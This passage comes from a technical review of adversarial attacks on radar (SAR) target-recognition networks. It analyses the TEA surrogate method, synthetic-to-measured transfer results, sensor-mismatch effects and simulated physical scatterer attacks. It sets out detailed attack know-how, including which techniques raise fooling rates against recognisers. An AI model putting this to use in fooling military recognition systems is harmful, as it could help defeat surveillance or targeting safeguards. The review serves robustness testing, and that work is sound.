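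The formula does not include the victim, so a high estimate guarantees little. Suppose the original surrogate's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the victim's, and C_orig is 0.8. The modified surrogate's similarity with the victim could then be anywhere from −0.52 to 0.68. Whether the estimate is useful depends on where real networks fall in that range.

Gaussian noise also imitates the difference between synthetic and measured images only crudely. It has equal power at all spatial frequencies, whereas Liao and colleagues found that SAMPLE's synthetic images have too much power at low frequencies. Noise cannot move a bright point that the simulator put in the wrong place, either.

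Peng and colleagues offer a second explanation, that a surrogate with a high C_noise is smooth around its synthetic images, which limits the data part of the mismatch however the measured images differ. This explanation does not require the noisy copy to resemble a measured image. The noise covers a wide neighbourhood. For the two ResNets, its standard deviation during fine-tuning was 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Over 4,096 pixels, the noise therefore has a typical length of 12.8, about three times the length of the largest perturbation allowed at 16/255.

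### Fine-tuning and architecture search

TEA modifies the surrogate in two stages. The first continues training on synthetic images for 20 epochs with the loss

L(g(s), y) − λ C_noise

The surrogate therefore learns to classify synthetic images correctly while keeping its gradient stable under noise. The factor λ, which is 1 in the main experiments, sets the importance of stability.

The second stage freezes the trained weights and searches for two settings of the architecture that maximise T. One setting controls the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a small change in the image can switch a unit on or off and abruptly alter the gradient. TEA replaces ReLU with a smooth version called Softplus:

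Softplus(x) = (1/k) log(1 + exp(kx))

Its slope, 1/(1 + exp(−kx)), rises gradually from 0 to 1, and more gradually when k is smaller. The search gave k = 3.25 for ResNet-18, 1.16 for ResNet-34 and 1.04 for ConvNeXt. The slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over an input range of about 1.4 at k = 3.25 and about 4.2 at k = 1.04.

The other setting concerns skip connections, which add a block's input h to the output F(h) of the block's layers. TEA changes the sum from h + F(h) to h + rF(h), where r lies between 0 and 1, so the unaltered input has more weight. The search tried 50 pairs of settings, using Bayesian optimisation to choose each new pair based on the earlier ones. It found r = 0.75 for both ResNets and 0.82 for ConvNeXt.

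The researchers also needed a rule for choosing the noise level without measured images. The estimate barely distinguishes one surrogate from another when the noise is very weak, which leaves every cosine close to 1, or very strong, which pushes C_noise towards 0. For fine-tuning, they chose the level at which the original surrogate's C_noise was about 0.5. For the search, they chose a level at which the fine-tuned surrogate's T was between 0.2 and 0.5.

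It is unclear which network this rule uses as the original surrogate g₀. In one passage, Peng and colleagues describe the search as comparing the modified network with the fine-tuned one. C_orig would then be exactly 1 at the start of the search, and T could not be below 0.5 unless C_noise were negative. Yet T was 0.27 at the noise level they used for ResNet-18, so the comparison was probably with the network before fine-tuning. If so, fine-tuning had already changed the gradient's direction considerably, because a T of 0.27 allows an average C_orig of at most about 0.53. Transfer improved anyway, which suggests that staying close to the original surrogate is not essential.

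### Testing the estimate

Peng and colleagues tested whether T predicts attack success by giving ResNet-18 one hundred random combinations of k and r, then comparing each version's T with its average attack success rate (ASR) against the eleven victims. They repeated the test on the fine-tuned ResNet-18. The table gives the Pearson correlations, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.

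| Surrogate | C_noise alone and ASR | T and ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 before fine-tuning | 0.616 | 0.850 |
| ResNet-18 after fine-tuning | 0.774 | 0.942 |

A correlation of 0.942 means that the estimate accounts for about 89% of the variation in success among these versions, which is a strong result for a quantity computed without any measured images. Adding C_orig clearly helped.

The test is narrow because all one hundred versions share the same weights and differ in only two settings. Some values of these settings are also extreme. When r is close to 0, the network's trained layers have almost no effect, and its attacks would probably fail. Part of the correlation may therefore come from separating broken networks from working ones, which is easier than ranking the working ones.

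The test also does not show that an attacker can use T to choose between architectures. For an unmodified surrogate, C_orig is 1 by definition, so the estimate depends entirely on C_noise. To choose between ResNet-34 and ConvNeXt, whose S2M success rates differed by 21 points, an attacker would need evidence that C_noise ranks unrelated networks correctly.

### Results with PGD

TEA improved all three synthetic surrogates. Their published averages over eleven victims rose from 24.97% to 47.36% for ResNet-18, from 17.63% to 46.10% for ResNet-34, and from 39.02% to 52.72% for ConvNeXt. Peng and colleagues describe these results as near the baseline of measured-to-measured (M2M) attacks.

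For ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt, the next table corrects the published averages so that each row covers the same victims.

| Surrogate | Victims | S2M | S2M with TEA | M2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 25.5% | 48.5% | 51.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 11 | 17.6% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 10 | 34.8% | 49.1% | 53.4% |

The correction matters most for ConvNeXt, whose published averages differ by only 0.6 points after TEA, although the gap on the same ten victims is 4.3 points. The claim still holds for averages with PGD, since TEA removed 77% to 89% of the original gap.

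The results for individual victims vary much more. The table below shows the success rate with TEA and, in brackets, the difference in percentage points from the M2M attack with the same surrogate architecture.

| Victim | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 44.46% (−7.1) | 38.44% (−1.8) | 36.58% (+6.0) |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 29.74% (−23.4) | 27.73% (−21.3) | 41.34% (−6.6) |
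| MobileNetV2 | 29.22% (−26.1) | 36.06% (−12.6) | 44.09% (−5.5) |
| RegNet | 43.12% (−13.9) | 36.43% (−19.9) | 54.94% (+5.4) |
| EfficientNet | 54.50% (−5.7) | 42.23% (−10.4) | 49.81% (−29.5) |
| DenseNet-121 | 41.34% (−20.5) | 42.08% (−10.7) | 26.39% (−16.1) |
| ResNet-18 | 35.61% | 32.71% (−22.6) | 24.39% (−8.7) |
| Swin Transformer | 64.24% (+35.6) | 58.96% (+28.2) | 86.84% (−13.2) |
| ConvNeXt | 67.58% (+25.6) | 66.25% (+17.9) | 89.37% |
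| Vision Transformer | 62.01% (+1.6) | 77.99% (+15.2) | 79.93% (+20.9) |
| VGG-16 | 49.14% (+0.4) | 48.18% (−0.2) | 46.25% (+4.4) |

With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, TEA does much better than M2M against Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt but much worse against ShuffleNetV2, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121, and these differences offset each other in the average. Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt are closely related in design, so the average nearly counts one kind of victim twice. Without them, M2M succeeds on 56.0% of images and TEA on 44.2%, a gap of 11.8 points. Excluding them also widens the gap for ResNet-34 to 9.4 points. Measured images therefore still give a considerable advantage against most of the ordinary convolutional networks.

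TEA barely changed the success rate of attacks on DenseNet-121. The rate rose by two or three points with the ResNet surrogates and fell by one point with ConvNeXt, the only decrease among the 33 surrogate-victim pairs. A smoother surrogate evidently does not help against every network, and the published results do not explain this exception.

### Stronger attacks reopen the gap

PGD on an unmodified surrogate is a weak baseline for an attacker with measured images. With the same measured ResNet-18, three other algorithms succeeded on nearly 80% of images. TEA can also be combined with those algorithms, so a fair comparison uses the same algorithm on both sides. The table shows the published ResNet-18 averages over ten victims for M2M and eleven for S2M.

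| Attack | M2M | S2M | S2M with TEA | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.87% | 24.97% | 47.36% | 4.5 points |
| Translation-invariant attack (TI) | 78.67% | 42.50% | 56.23% | 22.4 points |
| Cross-domain attack (CDA) | 79.53% | 39.50% | 49.28% | 30.3 points |
| Beyond ImageNet attack (BIA) | 79.01% | 41.09% | 49.07% | 29.9 points |
| Cosine-similarity attack (CS-UA) | 47.99% | 25.69% | 34.03% | 14.0 points |

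TEA helped every algorithm, but it came close to M2M only with PGD. With the two generator-based attacks, CDA and BIA, it removed less than a quarter of the gap. Peng and colleagues point out that BIA targets the surrogate's internal features, while TEA aligns gradients. That cannot explain the result for CDA, which raises the surrogate's loss much as PGD does. Perhaps a generator trained on synthetic images learns details that measured images lack, and changing the surrogate does not prevent this.

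These comparisons set S2M surrogates improved by TEA's fine-tuning and architecture search against M2M surrogates that received neither. Both stages would work just as well on a network trained with measured images, and if smoothness is what helps, that network's attacks should improve too. Applying TEA to both surrogates would separate the effect of measured images from the effect of a smoother network.

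For an organisation testing its own recogniser, the absolute rates are more important than the gap. The translation-invariant attack with a TEA surrogate fooled the victims on 56% to 58% of images for all three architectures, while PGD with a plain synthetic ResNet-34 reached 17.63% at the same budget. The published figure for the ResNet-34 combination is 58.81% in one passage and 56.81% in the table of components, but this difference is small compared with the improvement.

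### Which parts of TEA matter

Peng and colleagues tested the components by adding them one at a time. The table gives average success rates over the eleven victims.

| Surrogate and attack | Original | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then search using C_noise | Fine-tuning, then search using T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 24.97% | 35.07% | 38.75% | 47.36% |
| ResNet-18, TI | 42.50% | 44.14% | 46.96% | 56.23% |
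| ResNet-34, PGD | 17.63% | 31.19% | 43.06% | 46.10% |
| ResNet-34, TI | 27.41% | 39.87% | 54.11% | 56.81% |
| ConvNeXt, PGD | 39.02% | 46.62% | 47.94% | 52.72% |
| ConvNeXt, TI | 52.61% | 57.82% | 54.07% | 58.34% |

With PGD, fine-tuning accounted for roughly half of the total improvement for each architecture. The search accounted for the rest, but it helped only with a suitable objective. For ConvNeXt with the translation-invariant attack, fine-tuning alone gave a success rate of 57.82%, and searching on C_noise alone lowered it to 54.07%. C_orig is meant to prevent this, and including it in the objective raised the rate to 58.34%, barely above fine-tuning alone.

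The table has no row for the search without fine-tuning. In the test of the estimate, random settings of k and r gave higher average and maximum success rates after fine-tuning than before it, which suggests why the order matters.

Randomness in training noticeably affects the results. When Peng and colleagues repeated TEA on ResNet-18 five times, they averaged 45.22%, two points below the single result in their main comparison. Repeated searches on the same fine-tuned network usually gave similar results, so most of the variation came from fine-tuning. Differences of a point or two between methods are therefore unreliable without repeated runs.

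The noise level used in the search made little difference, with success rates between 45.05% and 47.21% across the nine levels tested. Negative values of λ, which make the gradient less stable, reduced transfer, and positive values improved it. The highest success rate, 56.31% at λ = 10, exceeded that of the measured ResNet-18 with PGD, but an attacker without measured images could not know that this run was the best. The researchers kept λ = 1 because its results were the most stable.

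They developed and tested these rules on the same dataset and the same eleven victims, though. Testing on another dataset would show whether a C_noise of 0.5 is a generally useful starting point or just happens to suit SAMPLE.

### Comparison with other ways to improve a surrogate

Computer-vision researchers had already proposed several changes to surrogates that help attacks transfer between networks trained on photographs. Peng and colleagues applied seven of them to the synthetic surrogates. The table shows PGD's average success rates against all eleven victims.

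| Method | What it changes | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 24.97% | 17.63% | 39.02% |
| Skip gradient method (SGM) | Favours gradients that pass through skip connections | 25.24% | 17.49% | not tested |
| Linear backpropagation (LinBP) | Treats some activations as linear when computing the gradient | 23.42% | 15.49% | not tested |
| Continuous backpropagation (ConBP) | Uses smooth activation slopes when computing the gradient | 23.37% | 34.63% | not tested |
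| Intrinsic adversarial attack (IAA) | Searches activation and skip-connection settings for a different objective | 31.63% | 31.67% | 40.38% |
| Little robust surrogate (LRS) | Trains the surrogate on slightly perturbed images | 30.50% | 29.44% | 44.59% |
| Distribution-relevant attack (DRA) | Fine-tunes the gradient to follow the density of the data | 32.13% | 25.55% | 42.85% |
| Dark surrogate model (DSM) | Trains a new surrogate on the first one's class probabilities | 31.26% | 28.94% | 41.99% |
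| TEA | Fine-tunes for a stable gradient, then searches architecture settings | 47.36% | 46.10% | 52.72% |

TEA beat the best alternative by 8 to 15 points, much more than its results varied between runs. The methods that alter only the gradient calculation were unreliable. ConBP, for example, nearly doubled the success rate with ResNet-34 but slightly reduced it with ResNet-18.

IAA is the method closest to TEA because it searches similar settings. It chooses them to align the surrogate's gradient with the distribution of the surrogate's training data. For ResNet-18, this led to an activation sharpness of k = 32.38, which makes the activation almost an ordinary ReLU, while TEA's search found k = 3.25. Fine-tuning alone also beat IAA for ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt, so TEA's advantage over IAA comes from both stages.

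LRS helped all three surrogates. This is consistent with *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, which found that slight adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother with little loss of alignment. For ConvNeXt, LRS came within about two points of TEA's fine-tuning stage.

The researchers chose settings for every rival except IAA by attacking six more networks they had trained on the synthetic images. An S2M attacker could do the same, so the comparison is realistic. But this tuning may have put the rivals at a disadvantage, since settings that transfer well between networks trained on synthetic images may not suit one trained on measured images. For SGM, the chosen setting left ResNet-34 unchanged. The table therefore shows what each method achieved when tuned without measured images, and some could do better with settings chosen another way.

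### Recognition accuracy and transfer

Inkawhich and colleagues had improved recognition of measured images on SAMPLE by adding noise to the synthetic training images and using dropout. Peng and colleagues tested whether the same techniques also improve the transfer of attacks from an S2M surrogate. They averaged the results for each modified surrogate over five runs.

| ResNet-18 surrogate | Accuracy on measured images | Attack success rate |
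|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.47% | 24.97% |
| Noise added to training images | 90.91% | 17.56% |
| Dropout | 81.13% | 20.86% |
| TEA fine-tuning | 77.37% | 36.24% |
| TEA fine-tuning and architecture search | 46.82% | 45.22% |

The most accurate surrogate produced the least successful attacks, and the least accurate produced the most successful. Assessing a recogniser with the noise-trained surrogate would have given an attack success rate well under half that of full TEA.

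The comparison between noise training and TEA fine-tuning is the most informative because both use noisy copies of the synthetic images. Noise training requires the network to label noisy images correctly, which improves the final decision but does not directly constrain the gradient. TEA fine-tuning requires the gradient on the noisy image to point in the same direction as on the clean one. It improved both accuracy and transfer, so the two goals do not always conflict.

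It is less clear why attacks transfer worse from the noise-trained surrogate than from the original network. The surrogate may learn to rely on a few strong features that survive the noise, while the victims, trained without noise, also use finer detail. Measuring the gradient alignment between the noise-trained surrogate and the victims would help test this.

The architecture search has a more obvious drawback. It changes the activation function and the skip connections but keeps the weights the network learned for its original architecture, and accuracy fell from 77.37% to 46.82%. The attack needs only a useful gradient direction on synthetic images, and that direction evidently improved even though classification got worse.

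Peng and colleagues also plotted the surrogate's internal features for synthetic and measured images, and found that the two groups overlapped more after TEA. They interpret the overlap as better generalisation, but the fall in accuracy means this interpretation needs care, because the two kinds of image can overlap even if the network no longer separates the vehicle classes.

Accuracy is not a reliable sign of good transfer among the three unmodified surrogates either. ConvNeXt was the least accurate and its attacks transferred best, but attacks from ResNet-18, the most accurate, transferred better than those from ResNet-34. Differences in architecture and smoothness probably matter more among these networks.

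All of this evidence comes from one dataset, and the table covers only one architecture. The evidence is enough to show that recognition accuracy should not replace an attack test, but not to establish how accuracy relates to attack success in general, particularly for simulations so poor that the surrogate recognises almost nothing.

### Later methods

*Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* takes a similar approach in three stages. FUA first fine-tunes the surrogate to obtain suitable starting weights. It then generates a uniformly distributed substitute dataset and fine-tunes the surrogate again with a loss that smooths its decision boundary. Finally, it freezes the weights and modifies the activation functions and skip connections. An estimate of synthetic-to-measured (S2M) transfer guides the process.

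FUA differs from TEA mainly in its middle stage, which addresses the weakest part of TEA's argument, the use of Gaussian noise in place of measured images. However, a uniform dataset does not necessarily look more like measured radar images. If the dataset works by making the surrogate smooth over a wider region, FUA would support the explanation that smoothness matters more than realism. The study reports that every stage contributes and that FUA outperforms earlier methods across various attack algorithms. Although the paper's title includes the word "resistance", the framework strengthens the attack, which helps defenders by giving them a more demanding test.

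Wan and colleagues change more of the attack. Their generator disrupts features in a network's intermediate layers, and an attention module reduces the effect of differences between data domains. TEA could in principle supply a better surrogate for such a generator, but its small gains with CDA and BIA suggest the benefit might be limited.

Zhang, Li and Zhao (2026) propose another approach, dual-diversity augmentation, in *Towards Data-Free and Model-Agnostic Black-Box Attacks*. *SAIPAS* cites it alongside TEA as a response to differences between the surrogate's and the victim's data, and says it uses diversity in inputs and features. This description does not establish whether the attack is S2M. "Data-free" usually means that the attacker does without the victim's training data, so the surrogate could still be trained on photographs or on another measured dataset, in which case the attack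 would not be S2M.

### Victims trained to resist perturbations

Peng and colleagues trained their eleven victim recognisers with an ordinary classification loss, without adversarial training, added noise or random shifts. TEA's results therefore describe undefended recognisers, and no S2M success rate against an adversarially trained victim appears to have been published.

Adversarial training would probably reduce those rates. It usually makes a network's loss less sensitive to small changes in the image, so a perturbation that is only weakly aligned with the victim's gradient has less effect. But an adversarially trained victim is also smoother, and its gradient might align better with a TEA surrogate's. Experiments would be needed to measure the size of each effect.

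A useful experiment would train several victims on SAMPLE's measured images at different levels of adversarial training, keep the 17-degree images for testing, and attack each victim with plain synthetic, TEA and measured surrogates. It would also need to report accuracy on unaltered images, because adversarial training can reduce it. The transfer tests would still be needed alongside white-box tests of the same victims, because some defences only make the victim's own gradient uninformative. This stops a white-box attack such as PGD but may leave the victim vulnerable to perturbations from a separate surrogate.

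## Sensor knowledge: mismatch tests and simulated physical attacks

Every synthetic-to-measured (S2M) result on SAMPLE comes from an attacker whose simulator had the victim radar's settings. An outsider would have to discover or guess those settings. No published S2M experiment appears to measure how a wrong guess affects the attack's success, so the evidence has to come from the physics of the image, recognition tests, and studies that simulate changes to the scene instead of to the pixels.

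### What a simulation has to assume

| Setting | What it changes in the image | Could an outsider learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Azimuth | Which surfaces reflect, and where the bright points and the shadow fall | Partly: a satellite's orbit is predictable, an aircraft's route much less so |
| Elevation | Length of the shadow, position of raised parts, reflections from the ground | As for azimuth |
| Centre frequency | How echoes from neighbouring points combine | Plausibly, because the radar transmits it |
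| Bandwidth | Resolution in range | Plausibly, although the processor need not use all of it |
| Polarisation | Relative brightness of differently shaped parts | Plausibly for the transmitted wave, hardly for the received one |
| Image formation | Blur, side lobes, focus and pixel spacing | Hardly, because it happens after reception |
| Cropping and scaling | Position of the vehicle, and how echo strength becomes pixel brightness | Hardly, because it happens inside the recogniser |

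Peng and colleagues argue that an attacker could obtain the viewing geometry, frequency and resolution. They do not discuss how the attacker would learn the polarisation, the image-formation method or the victim's cropping and scaling, so the table's entries for those are inferences. In general, an attacker can learn something about the signal a radar transmits, but much less about how the radar processes the echoes.

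The attacker, who owns the vehicle, knows which way it faces but not where the radar will be. If the attacker gets the azimuth wrong by five degrees, a point three metres from the vehicle's centre moves by about 0.26 m, roughly the smallest distance that the MSTAR radar can resolve. Different corners may also come into view.

An error in the depression angle θ affects the shadow much more than the vehicle. On flat ground, a point at height h casts a shadow that ends h/tan θ behind it. The point itself appears h·tan θ too close to the radar, because its echo arrives before that of the ground beneath it. For a point 2.5 m above the ground, a change from 15 to 17 degrees shortens the shadow from 9.3 m to 8.2 m but moves the point in the image by only 0.09 m. A perturbation computed for the wrong angle would therefore miss the end of the shadow by several pixels while still roughly fitting the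 vehicle.

The centre frequency f affects whether echoes from points too close to separate reinforce or cancel each other. Echoes from two points a distance d apart in range differ by 2df/c cycles, where c is the speed of light. For points 0.1 m apart, the difference is 6.0 cycles at 9.0 GHz, so the echoes reinforce each other. At 9.6 GHz, the frequency that *SAIPAS* gives for MSTAR, the difference is 6.4 cycles, and two equal echoes combine to only about 31% of their maximum strength. A simulator with a 6% frequency error could therefore show a bright point where the radar records a faint one.

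Bandwidth, the span of frequencies in each pulse, determines how far apart two points must be in range for the radar to separate them:

range resolution = c / (2B)

MSTAR's 591 MHz bandwidth gives a range resolution of about 0.25 m, and a 300 MHz bandwidth would give 0.5 m. Two scattering points 0.4 m apart in range would appear separately with the first bandwidth and merge with the second. Researchers usually quote MSTAR's resolution as one foot, or 0.30 m. The difference probably comes from the processor's window, a weighting that weakens side lobes but also widens each point.

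For the azimuth axis, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, give the pixel spacing as

cη / (4f sin(φ/2))

Here φ is the angle through which the line of sight to the vehicle turns while the radar collects the image, and η depends on how finely the processor samples the result. With η = 1, a spacing of 0.25 m at 9.6 GHz requires φ to be about 3.6 degrees. An outsider who knew the frequency and bandwidth would therefore also need to know how much of the flight path the processor had used.

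Polarisation is the orientation of the wave's electric field. MSTAR's radar transmitted and received horizontally polarised waves, a combination written as HH. Plates, edges and corners respond differently to other combinations of transmitted and received polarisation, so the same vehicle can produce a different pattern of strong and weak reflections. The transmitted signal does not show which polarisation the radar receives.

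Image formation can change pixels by more than an attack does. Without a window, the first side lobe beside an isolated bright point has about 22% of the point's amplitude. *SAIPAS* uses a window in its simulation that keeps the highest side lobe 30 decibels below the peak, or at about 3% of its amplitude. If pixel brightness is proportional to amplitude and the point has the maximum brightness of 1, the windowed and unwindowed images differ by about 0.19 beside the point, three times the attack budget of 16/255.

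The effect of a given perturbation on the victim model depends on how the image is cropped and scaled. Suppose one recogniser uses a linear scale and another a logarithmic scale that covers 50 decibels. On the linear scale, a change of 16/255 adds 6% of the maximum amplitude to a pixel, enough to make a shadow pixel at 1% of the maximum seven times as strong. On the logarithmic scale, the same change multiplies a pixel's amplitude by about 1.4, however bright the pixel is. A surrogate trained with the wrong scale would therefore give the attacker a wrong estimate of how much the shadow and the bright points can change.

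Even the specifications of a well-documented radar can be incomplete. *SAIPAS* takes MSTAR's frequency, bandwidth, range, polarisation and pixel spacing from the dataset's metadata, but has to estimate the pulse duration, aircraft speed, pulse rate and sampling rate from similar radars. It also has to assume how bright a simulated echo would appear in the images, because their brightness scale is arbitrary.

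### The attacker on SAMPLE

An attacker using SAMPLE has none of these problems, because the synthetic images already match their measured partners in viewing angle, radar settings and image formation, and Peng and colleagues cropped and scaled both kinds the same way. Their success rates therefore apply to a very well-informed attacker, such as the radar's owner testing its own system. An outsider would probably succeed less often.

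The group's earlier attack, which transferred from SARSIM's simulated images to MSTAR, may have involved a resolution mismatch. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists SARSIM's resolution as 0.1 m and MSTAR's as 0.3 m. The attack's high success rate suggests that it can work despite some error in the sensor settings, but the experiment didn't test matched resolutions for comparison.

### Mismatch tests on SAMPLE

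Peng and colleagues tested three departures from the ideal S2M setting, each with and without TEA, their method of improving the surrogate. In the first two, they degraded the synthetic images used to train the surrogate. In one, they multiplied the pixels by random noise that imitates speckle, and in the other, they applied a median filter, which blurs fine detail by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

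With either change, TEA's success rate stayed about the same, and Peng and colleagues report slight improvements over the baseline. They suggest that a simulation mainly has to get the vehicle's electromagnetic structure right, and that an attacker might be able to use less realistic images than SAMPLE's.

That reading is reasonable for fine texture but less convincing as a general claim about image quality. Attacks from the same surrogate had succeeded less often when its training images contained Gaussian noise, so the type or strength of the noise seems to matter. Peng and colleagues also tested only one version of each degradation, so their results cannot show where transfer would start to fail.

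Neither test reproduces the effect of a wrong sensor setting. Speckle noise changes the strength of each pixel but leaves every bright point where it is, whereas a wrong viewing angle moves the points and can add or remove some. The median filter is more like a loss of resolution, but it works on pixel magnitudes. A radar with a smaller bandwidth adds the complex echoes of neighbouring points before the magnitudes are computed, so two strong points can merge into one bright point or nearly cancel. The filter cannot reproduce this because pixel magnitudes contain no phase.

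For the third test, Peng and colleagues trained the surrogate on a random 70% of the synthetic images and the victims on a random 70% of the measured ones. Transfer fell, but TEA still improved it. If they drew the two subsets independently, about 49% of SAMPLE's views (roughly 660 of 1,345) would have appeared in both training sets.

The two subsets contained different examples, but both came from the same ten vehicles, the same range of angles and matched radar settings. The test also gave every network less training data, which alone could have reduced transfer. Training the surrogate and the victims on the same 70% of views would separate the two effects. Peng and colleagues leave mismatches in the imaging algorithm, the imaging settings and the viewing geometry to future work.

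### Recognition under changed angles, band and polarisation

*ATRNet-STAR*, a public dataset of 194,324 measured images, provides indirect evidence on some of these settings. It comes from China's National University of Defense Technology, where most of Peng's group also works. A drone recorded 40 types of civilian vehicle at a resolution of 0.12 to 0.15 m, using four depression angles, two frequency bands and all four combinations of horizontal and vertical polarisation.

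Liu and colleagues trained ten recognition networks under one set of conditions and tested them under another, with no attacker. The table shows the accuracy of the best network in each test and of ResNet-18, the architecture Peng and colleagues used most. Guessing would give 2.5% accuracy.

| Change between training and test | Training images | Best network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68,091 | 96.4% | 90.6% |
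| X band to Ku band (a higher frequency) | 27,711 | 89.2% | 83.1% |
| HH to the other three polarisations | 24,361 | 84.6% | 71.4% |
| Depression of 15 degrees to 30, 45 and 60 degrees | 24,361 | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Azimuths of 0–60 degrees to the rest of the circle | 18,636 | 29.0% | 14.9% |

The first row had far more training images than the others, so part of each drop may come from the smaller training set. The polarisation and depression tests allow a fairer comparison because their training sets were the same size, as were their test sets. ResNet-18 recognised more than twice as many images after the change in polarisation as after the change in depression angle.

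In the depression test, the best network's score fell as the angular change grew, from 63.2% at 30 degrees to 45.1% at 45 degrees and 21.3% at 60 degrees. All of these changes are large errors for an attacker who has some idea of the radar's position. The results do not show how an error of two or three degrees would affect the score.

The angle tests also handicap the network in a way that an S2M attacker can avoid. An attacker with a simulator can produce training images at all azimuths and many elevations, so the surrogate's training data can include the victim's angle. The attacker still has to choose a synthetic image on which to compute the perturbation, which is difficult when the angle is uncertain. A universal perturbation avoids that choice, so uncertainty about the angle might weaken it less than it weakens PGD.

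Mismatches in frequency and polarisation seem to matter less, at least for recognition. An attack could be more sensitive to either one, because a perturbation has to suit the victim network's response to individual pixels, whereas a network can still identify a truck when several of its bright points have changed strength.

The victim's input also affects how much the sensor settings matter. Two of the ten networks used complex images, which retain the phase. One of them, LDSF, fell from 88.2% under matched conditions to 60.9% when the band changed and 55.1% when the polarisation changed. Liu and colleagues attribute such losses to phase being sensitive to sensor parameters. Peng and colleagues' victims used single-channel images scaled between 0 and 1, so their S2M results provide little evidence about recognisers that use phase.

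Changing the surroundings hurt recognition as much as changing the angle. The best of the networks trained on vehicles in open terrain scored 33.6% when recognising them in a city, a factory site or woodland. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the radar could still fail by simulating the wrong surroundings. Liu and colleagues did not test a change in resolution, citing cost, so *ATRNet-STAR* offers no evidence on bandwidth.

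### From pixel changes to radar echoes

Even with the right sensor settings, an outsider could change only the scene, because, as Ye and colleagues point out, the radar system creates the victim's image internally. This severely limits the possible perturbations. PGD chooses a separate value for each of the 4,096 pixels in a cropped SAMPLE image. The standard model of a scattering centre describes each added echo with seven numbers, for properties such as strength, position and length. An attack that adds three echoes therefore has 21 numbers to choose, and each echo spreads over several pixels in a pattern that the radar and its processor determine.

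Echoes also add as complex numbers. Let z be the original complex value of a pixel and e the contribution of the added echo. The new brightness is |z + e|, which can lie anywhere between

| |z| − |e| | and |z| + |e|

depending on their relative phase. A digital attack darkens a pixel as easily as it brightens one. To darken a pixel with an added echo, e must be nearly opposite in phase to z. Since a shift of less than a centimetre can reverse the phase of e, darkening that works in one viewing geometry may turn into brightening in another.

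Some simulations leave out interference between the vehicle's echoes and those from the added scatterers. Ye and colleagues, for example, compute the perturbed image as the sum of two real-valued images, the measured one and that of the added scatterers, so their results don't include this interference.

The effect of an added echo can also depend on how the victim recogniser scales its images, a step the attacker cannot see. If the recogniser divides each image by its brightest pixel, an echo twice as strong as the previous maximum would halve the brightness of everything else.

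Physical changes are less constrained than digital ones in that they need not be subtle. *SAIPAS* argues that people find radar images so hard to interpret that a few extra bright points may attract little attention. Its attack therefore has no pixel budget comparable to 16/255, and its success rates cannot be compared directly with those of digital attacks.

Peng and colleagues suggest that electronically controlled surfaces could reproduce digital perturbations in the radar's echoes. Their experiments do not test this, and *SAIPAS* describes the technology as still developing.

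### Simulated scatterers on measured images

Researchers have tried to narrow this gap by restricting perturbations to echoes that a physical object might produce. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called SMGAA. It searches for parameters of simulated scatterers that raise the victim model's loss, then adds their computed echoes to an MSTAR image.

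In simulated tests on eight networks, the average fooling rate was 53.7% with one scatterer, 77.1% with two and 87.2% with three, even though a few scatterers give the attacker far less freedom than changing every pixel. The perturbations also survived random noise and filtering better than ordinary pixel attacks did.

The 2022 study also used SMGAA's simulated scatterers for adversarial training, which raised AConvNet's accuracy under attack by more than 40% on average. Defences based on ordinary pixel attacks were almost ineffective against the scatterers. A recogniser that resists PGD may therefore still be vulnerable to changes in the scene, so its owner would need to test it against both.

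The simulated scatterers may not always be realistic. According to *SAIPAS*, SMGAA can place them in the vehicle's radar shadow, where a real object would return no signal. Ye and colleagues added a constraint meant to exclude such cases and attacked nine MSTAR classifiers to which they had full access. Their method succeeded significantly more often than SMGAA when both had to obey the constraint. Success rates from unconstrained simulations may therefore include perturbations that nobody could produce.

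Peng and colleagues later combined SMGAA with the S2M setting, in the test that comes closest to an outsider's physical attack. They computed three simulated scatterers for each of 100 synthetic SAMPLE images, ten per vehicle type, and transferred the scatterers to the matching measured images. The table shows the percentage of images on which each victim model failed.

| Victim | Synthetic ResNet-18 | Synthetic ResNet-18 with TEA |
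|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 31% | 40% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 28% | 35% |
| ResNet-18 | 21% | 28% |
| VGG-16 | 25% | 38% |
| Average | 26.25% | 35.25% |

TEA helped against all four victims, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But the individual rates are imprecise. With 100 images, a rate near 26% has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, even if the images are independent.

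Restricting perturbations to scatterers did not weaken the plain S2M attack. PGD with the synthetic ResNet-18 averaged 20.5% against the same four victims, and TEA raised this to 39.7%. SMGAA scored higher without TEA and gained less from it. The comparison is rough because PGD's figures cover all 1,345 images and its perturbations had a pixel budget.

Peng and colleagues give no result for a surrogate trained on measured images, so it is unknown how much having only synthetic images weakens SMGAA. The 87.2% from MSTAR can't be used for comparison because it comes from a different dataset and a different set of victims. They also report no test with randomly chosen scatterers. Three strong echoes might cause some errors wherever they appear, and those errors would not depend on the surrogate.

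The scatterers also benefited from SAMPLE's matched viewing angles and radar settings. The SMGAA attacker in S2M therefore has no access to measured images or to the pixels, but still knows the sensor.

### *SAIPAS* and an unknown viewing angle

*SAIPAS*, from Adelaide University, removes a different advantage, the attacker's knowledge of the radar's viewing angle. Earlier simulated physical attacks assumed this knowledge. *SAIPAS* searches for one arrangement of simulated reflectors that works over many angles. It calculates how each reflector's echo changes with the viewing angle and passes that echo through a simulation of the radar's processing.

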